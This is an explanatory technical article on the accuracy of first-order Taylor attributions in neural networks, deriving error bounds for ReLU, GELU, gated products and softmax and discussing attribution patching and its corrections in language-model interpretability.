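# First-order Taylor attributions for nonlinear units: accuracy, error bounds and faithfulness tests

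## What a first-order attribution claims

A first-order attribution is a score for how much one value in a neural network matters to the network's output. The value may be part of the input, such as a pixel, or an intermediate number the network computes. The score is the gradient of the output with respect to that value, multiplied by a change in the value. It is a prediction of roughly how much the output will change if the network is run again with the new value.

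The prediction would be exact for a linear network, but real networks are nonlinear and the formula omits their curvature. Researchers use it anyway because three passes through a network produce a score for every value, while testing each value directly can take billions of runs in a large model.

### Notation

A neural network is a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Linear functions, which compute weighted sums, alternate with nonlinear ones. A unit is a single nonlinear scalar computation, such as a neuron in a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It receives a number z, its pre-activation, and outputs f(z), its post-activation, where f is the activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

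The gradient collects the slopes of the output with respect to each number in the network. By the chain rule, the slope for a given number comes from multiplying the slopes of the steps along each path from that number to the output, then adding the products for all paths. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train most networks, computes all these slopes in one backward pass.

Let M be the single number that the explanation is about. For an image classifier it may be the score of one class. For a language model it is often the difference between the scores, or logits, of two candidate next words. Hold everything else fixed, and M becomes a function of one activation a, which may be a single number or a vector. Now add a change δ to a:

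- True effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)
- First-order estimate: D = ∇M(a) · δ
- Approximation error: E = Δ − D

The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient ∇M(a) by the matching entry of δ and sums the results. Taylor's theorem shows what E consists of. If M is smooth near a, then

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a. It measures how fast the gradient itself changes; for a single number it is just the ordinary second derivative. A first-order attribution keeps the term that is linear in δ and drops the rest, so E = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, build their analysis of attribution error in language models on this decomposition.

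### Two worked examples

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a linear example in which a model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments: M = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, M is $115,000. Removing the first investment gives δ = −100,000. The estimate, D = 1.05 × (−100,000) = −105,000, equals the true effect, so E is zero. E would be zero for any δ because a linear function's second derivatives are zero.

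The example also shows why an attribution doesn't use the gradient alone. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But the first investment produced most of the $115,000. Multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second. Ancona and colleagues call slopes of this sort local attributions and the products global ones.

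For M(a) = a² at a = 3, the gradient is 2a = 6 and H is 2, so the omitted second-order term is ½ × 2 × δ² = δ². All higher-order terms are zero.

| δ | True effect Δ | Estimate D | Error E | Error as share of true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.59 | −0.6 | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| −1 | −5 | −6 | 1 | 20% |
| −3 | −9 | −18 | 9 | 100% |

Every row uses the correct gradient, 6, which is the slope at a = 3. The rows differ in how far the estimate extends that slope, and a change 30 times larger makes the error 900 times larger. In the last row, where the value goes to zero, the estimate is twice the true change even though the gradient is correct.

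A first-order estimate can fail more abruptly when the function has a kink. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows a small network with two inputs and a hidden ReLU. With both inputs at 0, the ReLU outputs 2 and the network outputs 0.5. With both at −1, the ReLU is off, the network outputs 0.1, and the gradient with respect to both inputs is zero. That gradient is exactly right for small changes to either input, which leave the output unchanged. But raising both inputs from −1 to 0 increases the output by 0.4, and the first-order estimate of that increase is zero.

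### One formula, several baselines

An attribution describes a change between the actual value and a reference value, called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive attribution method has a baseline, whether or not its users state it. Common choices are zero, the average over the data, a sample from the training set, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

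Gradient times input, which multiplies each input feature by its own gradient, uses a baseline of zero. Deleting a feature with value x means changing it by δ = 0 − x, so D = −x · ∂M/∂x. Reversing the sign, so that output lost on deletion counts as the feature's contribution, gives gradient times input. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives it from an expansion of M(0) around the actual input. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that setting the feature to zero and rerunning the network measures the first-order term plus all the higher-order terms that belong to the feature alone.

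Zero is a less natural choice inside a network, where an activation of zero has no special meaning. Activation patching takes the replacement value from another prompt instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with the question of how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
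2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value.
3. Let the rest of the model run, and see how far the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
4. Repeat for the next activation.

Zeroing the activation would remove all the information it carries, including that the sentence is in English. Patching in the activation from the Louvre prompt changes only the information about the landmark.

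Attribution patching estimates the outcome of step 3 without running it. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, takes the difference between the two saved activations and multiplies it by the gradient on the prompt that would receive the patch. This is D again, with another δ:

| Score | a | Replacement value | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (sign reversed) | Input feature | 0 | −a |
| First-order estimate of zero ablation | Internal activation | 0 | −a |
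| Attribution patching | Internal activation on one prompt | Its value a′ on another prompt | a′ − a |

Two scores with different baselines therefore predict the results of different experiments. They can disagree without either being mistaken.

The estimate also depends on whether the gradient is taken at the input or at the baseline. Gradient times input uses the slope at the input. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) compares this with using the slope at the baseline, which gives the first-order term of an expansion around the baseline. For M(a) = a², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the slope at the input gives an estimate of 18 and the slope at the baseline gives 0, while the true difference is 9. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the slopes between the two points, would give 9. In patching, the same choice is the direction of the patch. Nanda's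 post inserts activations from a "clean" prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, into a run on a "corrupted" one, and takes the gradient on the corrupted run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, do the reverse.

### Origins and cost

The formula has appeared several times, for different purposes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. In a linear classifier, the weights give this ranking. For a deep network, Simonyan and colleagues used the first-order Taylor expansion around the image, whose weights are the gradient. Their saliency maps show the absolute gradient without multiplying it by the input. Shrikumar and colleagues found that the multiplication improved such maps substantially, and identified the product as a first-order estimate of the effect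 of setting the input to zero.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used a first-order attribution for pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to reduce the computation it needs. Their ideal test was to delete each feature map (one channel of a convolutional layer's output) in turn and record the change in the loss, but the image network VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps. As a substitute, they used the absolute value of gradient times activation, which is the size of D with the loss as M and zero as the baseline. They also gave the remainder that this omits, which is half the activation squared times the second derivative at some unknown point between zero and the activation. They neglected it, partly because of the calculation it would need and partly because they expected ReLUs to keep it small.

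Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that LeCun and colleagues published in 1990, uses the same expansion but keeps the second-order term and discards the first-order one, because the average gradient is close to zero by the end of training. Molchanov and colleagues replied that even when the average is near zero, gradients on individual examples are still sizeable, some positive and some negative, and that the absolute value captures them. Figurnov and colleagues independently arrived at a similar measure in 2016.

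Nanda applied the idea to language models because activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each patched component. Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one per prompt, to record the activations, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Each score then takes only a multiplication and a sum. Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text). Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or about 30,000 times less compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible search would patch whole layers first and split up only the ones that matter.

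Neurons require even more patches. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, and a careful study would repeat the patching over many prompt pairs. They recommend using attribution patching as a filter, by computing all the estimates, sorting them by size, and running activation patching from the top of the list down. This filter can tolerate inflated scores, because activation patching exposes them. An important component with a score near zero is a bigger problem, because nobody will get far enough down the list to test it.

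### What "faithful" can mean

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does under a stated intervention. For first-order attributions, people use "faithful" for at least three kinds of agreement, and evidence for one kind is often weak evidence for another.

The narrowest claim is that the estimate D is close to the true effect Δ for a single component, change and prompt. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with real patching on 14 pairings of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the pairing.

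Ranking components requires less accuracy than estimating the sizes of their effects. If every estimate were half the true value, the ranking would still be correct. Zhang and Wang's results include a milder case. On a factual-recall task, the attributions for the model Gemma-2-2B had an error of 52% by the measure above, yet the estimated order of components matched the true order better than in any other case they cite, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The lowest correlation they cite is 0.35, for Pythia-410M.

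An attribution method can rank components well overall and still misplace one that matters. On a task where GPT-2 must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. It missed L4H11, which ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate, because the estimate is 4.4 times too small. One such error barely changes a rank correlation over all heads, but it would leave an important component out of an explanation of how the model does the task.

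Even exact effects for single components do not establish whether the top-ranked components together reproduce the behaviour. Suppose that either of two components can produce the right answer alone. If a corrupted value is patched into one, the other still produces the answer, so each has a true effect of zero, though removing both destroys the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate and note that language models contain something similar in backup heads, which compensate when another head fails. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the loss. Nanda suspects that attribution patching may do better than real patching in these cases. The compensation cancels the effect over the full change but not at its start, where the gradient is taken, so the linear estimate will probably flag the backup head. If so, the attribution would be a poor estimate of Δ but would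 still identify a component that matters.

First-order estimates can also be exact for each activation alone but wrong for several together. Let M = a₁a₂ with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3. Zeroing either factor lowers M by 6, and the first-order estimate is exactly −6 each time. Zeroing both also lowers M by 6, but the two estimates add up to −12. The difference of 6 is again ½ δᵀHδ, and here it comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries of H, which record how one activation changes the slope of another. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the scores from gradient times input, from zeroing one feature at a time and from three related methods add up to the right total for every subset of features only if the model behaves linearly on the task.

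The 95% overlap on GPT-2 provides little evidence about joint behaviour, because the reference list came from patching heads one at a time. The overlap only measures agreement between two rankings. To test a proposed circuit, meaning a subset of components that is supposed to produce the behaviour, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching everything outside the circuit at once with values from corrupted prompts and checking whether the model still does the task.

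## The error at a single activation function

Patching can show that a first-order estimate is wrong. Finding out why means taking the network's nonlinear steps one at a time, and the simplest of these is a single unit. Let the unit have pre-activation z and activation function f, and let its output be the number to explain, so that M = f(z). The first-order estimate is then D = f′(z) · δ, and the error is

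E = f(z + δ) − f(z) − f′(z) · δ.

If the later layers of a real network only multiply the unit's output by a weight w, then Δ, D and E are also multiplied by w, and the results below still hold.

### ReLU: the distance past the kink

ReLU has slope 0 when z is negative and slope 1 when z is positive. At zero it has a kink, where the slope is undefined and software usually uses 0. If z and z + δ lie on the same side of the kink, the function is a straight line between them, so E is zero no matter how large δ is. An error appears only when the unit switches on or off:

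- **Switching on** (z < 0 < z + δ). The output rises from 0 to z + δ. The slope at z is 0, so the estimate is 0 and E = z + δ.
- **Switching off** (z > 0 > z + δ). The output falls from z to 0, so Δ = −z. The slope at z is 1, so the estimate is δ and E = −z − δ.

Both results equal |δ| − |z|. The kink is a distance |z| from the starting point, so the error is how far the change goes past the kink.

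The estimate misses the whole effect when a unit switches on. When a unit switches off, the estimate is too large by a factor of |δ|/|z|, which has no upper limit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a ReLU that has a bias of −10, so z = x − 10. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.01. Setting x to zero lowers z by 10.01, but only the first 0.01 of that changes the output, so the remaining 10 is error. At x = 9.99 the unit is off, and both the output and the score are zero. A change of 0.02 in the input therefore changes the score by about 10 and the output by only 0.01.

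### Smooth functions: a bound from curvature

Most language models use smooth activation functions, which have no kink, so their error builds up gradually. The change in f between two points is the sum of its slopes along the way:

f(z + δ) − f(z) = δ ∫₀¹ f′(z + tδ) dt

Here t is the fraction of the distance covered. Subtracting f′(z) · δ from both sides gives the error:

E = δ ∫₀¹ [f′(z + tδ) − f′(z)] dt

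So the error is δ times the difference between the average slope on the segment and the slope at its start.

Let L be the largest value of |f″| anywhere. The slope can't change faster than L per unit of z, so after a fraction t of the distance it has changed by at most L · t · |δ|. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, which gives

|E| ≤ ½ · L · δ².

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies the same inequality to the Hessian of a whole network. For a single unit, all it needs is L:

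| Function | f(z) | L | Where the curvature is largest | Range of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 | 0 | −0.129 to 1.129 |
| SiLU | z · σ(z) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.100 to 1.100 |
| tanh | tanh(z) | 4√3/9 ≈ 0.770 | ±0.66 | 0 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | √3/18 ≈ 0.096 | ±1.32 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Softplus with sharpness β | ln(1 + e^(βz))/β | β/4 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) derives the value of L for GELU. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) lists the same value alongside those for tanh, sigmoid and softplus with β = 1. The SiLU value follows from its second derivative, σ′(z) · (2 − z · tanh(z/2)). Both factors peak at z = 0, where they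 are ¼ and 2, so the second derivative peaks there at ½. It turns negative for larger |z| but never goes below −0.04, so ½ is also its largest absolute value.

Sigmoid's smaller constant L doesn't make it safer to explain than tanh, because the error bound also depends on δ, the size of the change in the unit's input. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, a network can replace every tanh with a sigmoid by doubling the weights going in and out and adjusting the biases. L is then eight times smaller, but δ² is four times as large and the output is multiplied by two, so the bound is the same.

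The bound is almost exact for small changes near the point of greatest curvature. Moving GELU's input from 0 to 0.1 changes its output by 0.05398. The first-order estimate is 0.05, so the error is 0.00398, and the bound is 0.00399.

### Why the curvature bound fails for ReLU

Softplus is a rounded ReLU that approaches ReLU as β grows. Letting β go to infinity in the softplus bound does not give a finite bound for ReLU, because with L = β/4 the bound is βδ²/8, which grows without limit.

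The bound grows in proportion to β, but the actual error levels off. For a move from z = −3 to z = 2, the softplus error is 1.84 at β = 1 and 2.00 at both β = 10 and β = 100, while the bound rises from 3.1 to 31 to 313. The ReLU formula gives an error of 5 − 3 = 2 for the same move.

The bound grows with β because it uses only the height of the peak in f″. The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 whatever β is, so the area under f″ is always 1, and a larger β makes the peak taller but narrower. The bound is calculated as if the slope changed at its peak rate over the whole distance δ. At β = 100 and δ = 5, the slope would rise by 125, but it can't actually rise by more than 1.

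A bound based on ReLU's second derivative can underestimate the error. That derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist, so leaving out the kink would give a bound of zero. Molchanov and colleagues expected ReLUs to keep the neglected remainder small in their pruning method. For a single ReLU, this is right as long as the change doesn't cross the kink.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) encountered the same divergence in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. To make explanations harder for an attacker to manipulate by perturbing the input, they proposed training with smooth functions such as softplus, because lower curvature limits how fast the gradient can change. To include ReLU networks, they treated the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, a spike with zero width and an area of one. The area is the total change in slope, which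 a bound on E can use directly.

### A bound from the change in slope

The integral formula for E contains only slopes. Replacing the difference in slopes at every point by its largest value gives a second bound:

|E| ≤ |δ| · max |f′(z + tδ) − f′(z)|, with the maximum taken over t from 0 to 1.

This also holds for ReLU, because a single kink doesn't affect the integral. If the change stays on one side of the kink, the slope is constant, so the bound and the error are both zero. If the change crosses the kink, the slope changes by 1 and the bound is |δ|. The true error is |δ| − |z|. The bound is too large by |z| because the original slope is still correct over the distance to the kink.

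For GELU, finding the maximum requires checking the slope at no more than four points. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that GELU's slope rises between −√2 and √2 and falls everywhere else, with a peak of 1.1289 at √2. It also shows that f′(−z) = 1 − f′(z), so the lowest slope is −0.1289, at −√2. The extreme slopes on any segment are therefore at its ends or at ±√2.

For small changes in a region of high curvature, the curvature bound is tighter. In the move from 0 to 0.1, the slope bound is 0.0080, twice the curvature bound, because it applies the final difference in slope to the whole distance, even though that difference builds up gradually. For large changes, the slope bound is tighter because it grows in proportion to |δ|, while the curvature bound grows in proportion to δ². The slopes of GELU span a range of 1.258, so the slope bound can't exceed 1.258 · |δ|. It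 is tighter from any starting point when |δ| exceeds 3.15. This threshold is 4.80 for SiLU and 2.60 for tanh.

The slope bound also depends on where the input changes. GELU is nearly straight between 3 and 8, so the error is only 0.06 in size even though δ is 5, and the slope bound is also 0.06. The curvature bound with L = 0.798 is 9.97, because L is GELU's maximum curvature, which occurs outside this segment. Using the largest curvature within the segment lowers the bound to 0.39.

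For an isolated unit with known endpoints, evaluating f at both ends gives the exact error, so neither bound is needed. The bounds are useful when only the maximum size of δ is known, or when the change reaching the unit is uncertain because it has passed through other nonlinear steps.

### A worked example: GELU from −3 to 2

Suppose a GELU unit has a pre-activation of −3 on one prompt and 2 on another, and attribution patching takes the gradient on the first prompt.

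1. The output is −0.004 at z = −3 and 1.954 at z = 2, so the true change is 1.96.
2. The slope at −3 is −0.012. Multiplied by δ = 5, it gives an estimate of −0.06.
3. The error is 1.96 − (−0.06) = 2.02.
4. The curvature bound is ½ × 0.798 × 25 = 9.97.
5. The largest slope on the segment is 1.129, at √2. It differs from the starting slope by 1.141, so the slope bound is 5 × 1.141 = 5.70.

The estimate has the wrong sign and is about 33 times too small. The sign is wrong because GELU is still decreasing at z = −3. As z increases from large negative values, GELU falls from nearly 0 to a minimum of −0.17 near z = −0.75, then rises.

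Both bounds hold, but they are 2.8 and 4.9 times the actual error. Even the tighter one only places the true effect between −5.76 and 5.64, so the estimate of −0.06 can't be trusted, and we can't tell whether the unit raises or lowers the output.

The ReLU formula gives an error of 2 for the same move, compared with 2.02 for GELU. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the outputs of the two functions differ by at most e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), which is 0.004 at z = −3 and 0.054 at z = 2. So when a GELU unit starts well to one side of its bend and ends well to the other, how far past zero it ends is a good first estimate of the error. This is less accurate when the starting slope is not close to 0 or 1, because the Taylor estimate multiplies that difference by δ.

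The estimate can be accurate even when δ is large. When z moves from 3 to 8, δ is 5, but the estimate is off by only about 1%. The error depends on whether the change carries z through the function's bend, which for GELU lies mostly between −√2 and √2. A change much smaller than this region causes little error wherever it starts, but a larger change causes little error only if z stays on one side of the region.

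### Saturation

A unit is saturated when its function is nearly flat at the current input, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large enough change in the input would change the output. Sigmoid and tanh are flat at both ends, while ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softplus are flat only on the left.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the same function with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output differs by 1 between these points, but the gradient at the input is zero, so the attribution is also zero. This violates the 2017 paper's sensitivity requirement, which states that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score.

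A slope of zero also doesn't show how far away the bend is. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that a ReLU with a pre-activation of −2 has a zero gradient, but that this doesn't make the feature behind it unimportant. By the error formula, the estimate of zero is correct for any increase of up to 2, but an increase of 3 produces an output of 1, which the estimate misses. The slope would also be zero at −0.1, where an increase of just over 0.1 switches the unit on, and at −100, where it would take an increase of more than 100. HETA finds a similar problem in the nearly flat parts of GELU and softplus. Their slopes do shrink with distance from the bend (GELU's is −0.012 at −3 and −0.0005 at −4), but in practice both of these slopes give a score close to zero.

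Using the second derivative at the starting point doesn't correct this error. For GELU at −3 it is −0.03, compared with 0.798 at the centre of the bend, and it has the wrong sign for a move to the right. Zhang and Wang added the term ½ · f″(z) · δ² to the attributions of neurons in language models and got errors above 750%, larger than without the correction. They blame this mainly on curvature in the rest of the network, so the figure doesn't measure the error from the unit alone.

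A zero score for a saturated unit can be correct. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje give the example of a network that computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), with both inputs equal to 1. The ReLU's pre-activation is −1. Setting one input to zero raises it to 0, so the ReLU stays off and y doesn't change, which matches the first-order estimate of zero. Setting both inputs to zero raises the pre-activation to 1, which switches the ReLU on and lowers y from 1 to 0. The first-order estimate is still zero, so it is off by 1, which is how far the pre-activation has moved past the kink at 0.

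Shrikumar and colleagues count this as a failure of both gradients and methods that change one input at a time, because they want a score that credits the inputs for the output they produce together. However, the gradient exactly predicts what happens when one input goes to zero.

### Swapping the start and end points

The true change from z to z + δ is the same size in both directions, and only the sign differs. The estimate uses the slope at the starting point, so swapping the two values can change it completely. For the GELU unit:

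| | From −3 to 2 | From 2 to −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | −0.012 | 1.085 |
| True change | 1.96 | −1.96 |
| First-order estimate | −0.06 | −5.43 |
| Error | 2.02 | 3.47 |
| Slope bound | 5.70 | 6.07 |
| Curvature bound | 9.97 | 9.97 |
| Error of a ReLU unit | 2 | 3 |

In the reverse direction, the estimate has the right sign but is 2.8 times too large. This error is larger than the one in the forward direction but does less harm in screening, because follow-up activation patching will show that the score is inflated, whereas a unit with a score of −0.06 will probably never be patched.

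The prompt on which the gradient is taken therefore determines which units a screen is likely to miss. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean prompt, and they identify one of two common causes of missed components as a pre-activation that is in a flat region on that prompt but not on the corrupted one. Nanda's original post takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, so the estimate tends to miss units that are inactive there but active on the clean prompt. These include units that fire only when the behaviour is present, which are often the ones a researcher is looking for. Kramár and colleagues present some preliminary evidence on which prompt to use but leave a thorough comparison to future work.

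Swapping the endpoints doesn't help if both are saturated. When tanh goes from −3 to 3, its output changes by 1.99. The slope is 0.0099 at both ends, so the estimate is 0.06 in one direction and −0.06 in the other. Any method that uses only the slopes at the two endpoints will miss this change, because the function is steep only between them.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

A score for the unit itself can avoid this error if the first-order estimate is computed from the post-activation f(z) instead of the pre-activation z. Activation patching gives the same result for either, since setting z to its new value also sets f(z) to its new value, but the first-order estimates differ. In the running example, with a weight w on the unit's output, the pre-activation estimate is −0.06w. The post-activation estimate uses the actual change in output and is 1.96w, which is exact if everything after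 the unit is linear.

Kramár and colleagues use post-activations for MLP neurons for this reason. Zhang and Wang's results support this choice indirectly. A second-order correction reduced the error by 56–67% for pre-activation neurons but by only 2–7% for post-activation ones. They take the small improvement as a sign that the output depends almost linearly on post-activations, but a second-order correction would also achieve little if the remaining error came mostly from higher-order terms.

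Moving the measurement past the nonlinearity works only for scoring the unit itself. When scoring a pixel, a word or a neuron in an earlier layer, backpropagation through f multiplies the gradient by f′(z). In the example that factor is −0.012, so the path through this unit contributes almost nothing to the score, even if most of the effect passes through it.

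## Gated products, attention and normalisation

A single unit has one input, so its attribution error comes entirely from the shape of one curve. Language models also contain operations in which several inputs interact, so the error also depends on which inputs change together. Gated layers multiply two numbers, attention divides a fixed amount of weight among positions in the text, and normalisation divides every number by a quantity that depends on all of them.

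### Gated products

Many recent models, including Llama 3, use gated neurons in their MLP layers. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs. It passes the first sum through an activation function to produce a gate g, then multiplies g by the second sum, the value v. The design is called SwiGLU when the activation function is SiLU and GeGLU when it is GELU.

The output is M = gv. If the gate changes by δ₁ and the value by δ₂, then:

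- True effect: Δ = vδ₁ + gδ₂ + δ₁δ₂
- First-order estimate: D = vδ₁ + gδ₂
- Error: E = δ₁δ₂

The error is zero if only one factor changes, however large the change. In the earlier product example, with a gate of 2, a value of 3 and a baseline of zero, each factor's score of 6 is exact for changing that factor alone, but the two scores add up to 12 for an output of 6. The excess is δ₁δ₂ = (−2) × (−3) = 6.

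Small joint changes cause little error. If the product starts at 6, raising both factors by 10% raises the output by 1.26, and the estimate is 1.2. For a large change, the error depends on the direction, as it does for a single unit. If both factors start at 0 and a patch sets them to 2 and 3, the output rises by 6 but the estimate is 0, because both slopes are zero at the start.

An activation earlier in the network usually feeds both factors of a product, and backpropagation adds the scores from the two paths. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, which multiplies a "query" by a "key". An input of 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, so the product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360.

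The estimate is exactly double only because the input supplies all of both factors. Suppose a component supplies 6 of the 12 in the query and 3 of the 15 in the key. Removing it lowers the product from 180 to 6 × 12 = 72, a loss of 108. The estimate is 6 × 15 + 3 × 12 = 126, too large by 6 × 3 = 18. For a component that feeds only the query, the estimate is exact. Because the overcount varies between components, the half rule, which halves the gradient at every product, can't correct it for all of them.

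In a gated neuron, the curvature of the activation function adds to this error. Suppose a SiLU gate of 2 multiplies a value of 3, giving an output of 6. The gate's pre-activation is 2.218, where the slope of SiLU is 1.098, so the attribution to the pre-activation is 2.218 × 1.098 × 3 = 7.31 instead of 6. An earlier activation that supplies both weighted sums in full would have an attribution of 7.31 + 6 = 13.31, more than twice the output.

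These errors disappear when the product gv itself is scored, as they do when an ordinary neuron's post-activation is scored. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) defines a neuron's activation as this product in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for anything further upstream still contain the errors.

### Softmax when one key changes

An attention head computes a query vector for the position that receives information, and a key vector and a value vector for each position it can read from. The dot product of the query with a key, usually after scaling, gives an attention score a. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

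sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a patch replaces the key at position j and nothing else. For any one query, only the score aⱼ changes. Let C be the sum of exp(aₖ) over all the other positions, which stays fixed. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(aⱼ) gives

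sⱼ = 1 / (1 + C · exp(−aⱼ)) = σ(aⱼ − ln C).

So the weight is a sigmoid of the score, as Kramár and colleagues point out, and its slope is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ). The slope is close to zero when the weight is close to 0 or 1. For a starting weight of 0.999 it is 0.000999:

| Fall in score | True fall in weight | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.010 |

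In the last row, the patch lowers the head's attention weight on the position from 0.999 to 0.043, and the estimate is 96 times too small. The opposite patch starts on a steeper part of the sigmoid, so its estimate is larger, at 0.415, but still less than half of the true change.

Replacing the query changes all the scores at once, so a single sigmoid no longer describes the attention weight. Saturation is still a problem, because every derivative of the softmax has the form sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) or −sⱼsₖ. If one weight is 0.999, these derivatives are all smaller than 0.001 in magnitude.

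### Recomputing the softmax exactly

Kramár and colleagues found this failure in the language model Pythia-12B. They asked the model for Barcelona's country in the clean prompt and Beijing's in the corrupted prompt. They then ranked the queries, keys, values and head outputs by true effect and by estimated effect. Many of the components that the estimate ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights substantially, as saturation would produce.

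Their method AtP* corrects this by calculating the softmax exactly and using the first-order estimate only for what comes after it. For queries, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the keys and attention weights, and compute the gradient of the output with respect to each weight.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and recompute the attention weights.
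4. Subtract the clean weights from the new ones, multiply each difference by the gradient for that weight, and add up the results.

In the example where the weight on one position falls from 0.999 to 0.043, assume the output gains 3 for each unit of weight on that position and nothing from the others. The ordinary estimate of the change in output is then −0.03, while the corrected estimate is −2.87. Any remaining error in the corrected estimate comes from the rest of the network.

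Keys need more work, because every later position compares its query with the same key. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key and query takes compute proportional to T³ for a prompt of T tokens. Kramár and colleagues give a method that reduces this to T². It works because changing one score leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged. The sigmoid gives the new weight for the changed position, and the others only need rescaling so that all the weights sum to 1. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

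On the Barcelona prompts in this 2024 work, the correction greatly reduced the number of important attention components that received low estimates. It accounted for most of the improvement from AtP*, which also includes GradDrop, a step that handles effects that cancel across layers. The ranking comparison covers one pair of prompts, but Kramár and colleagues also found the correction useful across 120 prompt pairs about names. They warn that their results may not carry over to other tasks, since they tested only a few.

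### Positions that hold the same information

The gradient for an attention score can be tiny even when no single weight is close to 1. Edin and colleagues call the cause attention self-repair. Let mⱼ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weight sⱼ. Raising the score aⱼ increases sⱼ at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and decreases every other weight sₖ at the rate sⱼsₖ. Multiplying these rates by the gradients and using the fact that the weights add up to 1 gives

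∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(mⱼ − mₖ), summed over all positions k other than j.

Under saturation, this is small because either sⱼ or all the other weights are small. It is also small if mⱼ and mₖ are nearly equal for every position with a substantial weight, because lowering one score then moves weight to positions that affect the output in nearly the same way.

Edin and colleagues illustrate this with three positions that have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two positions moves all the weight to the other one, so the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

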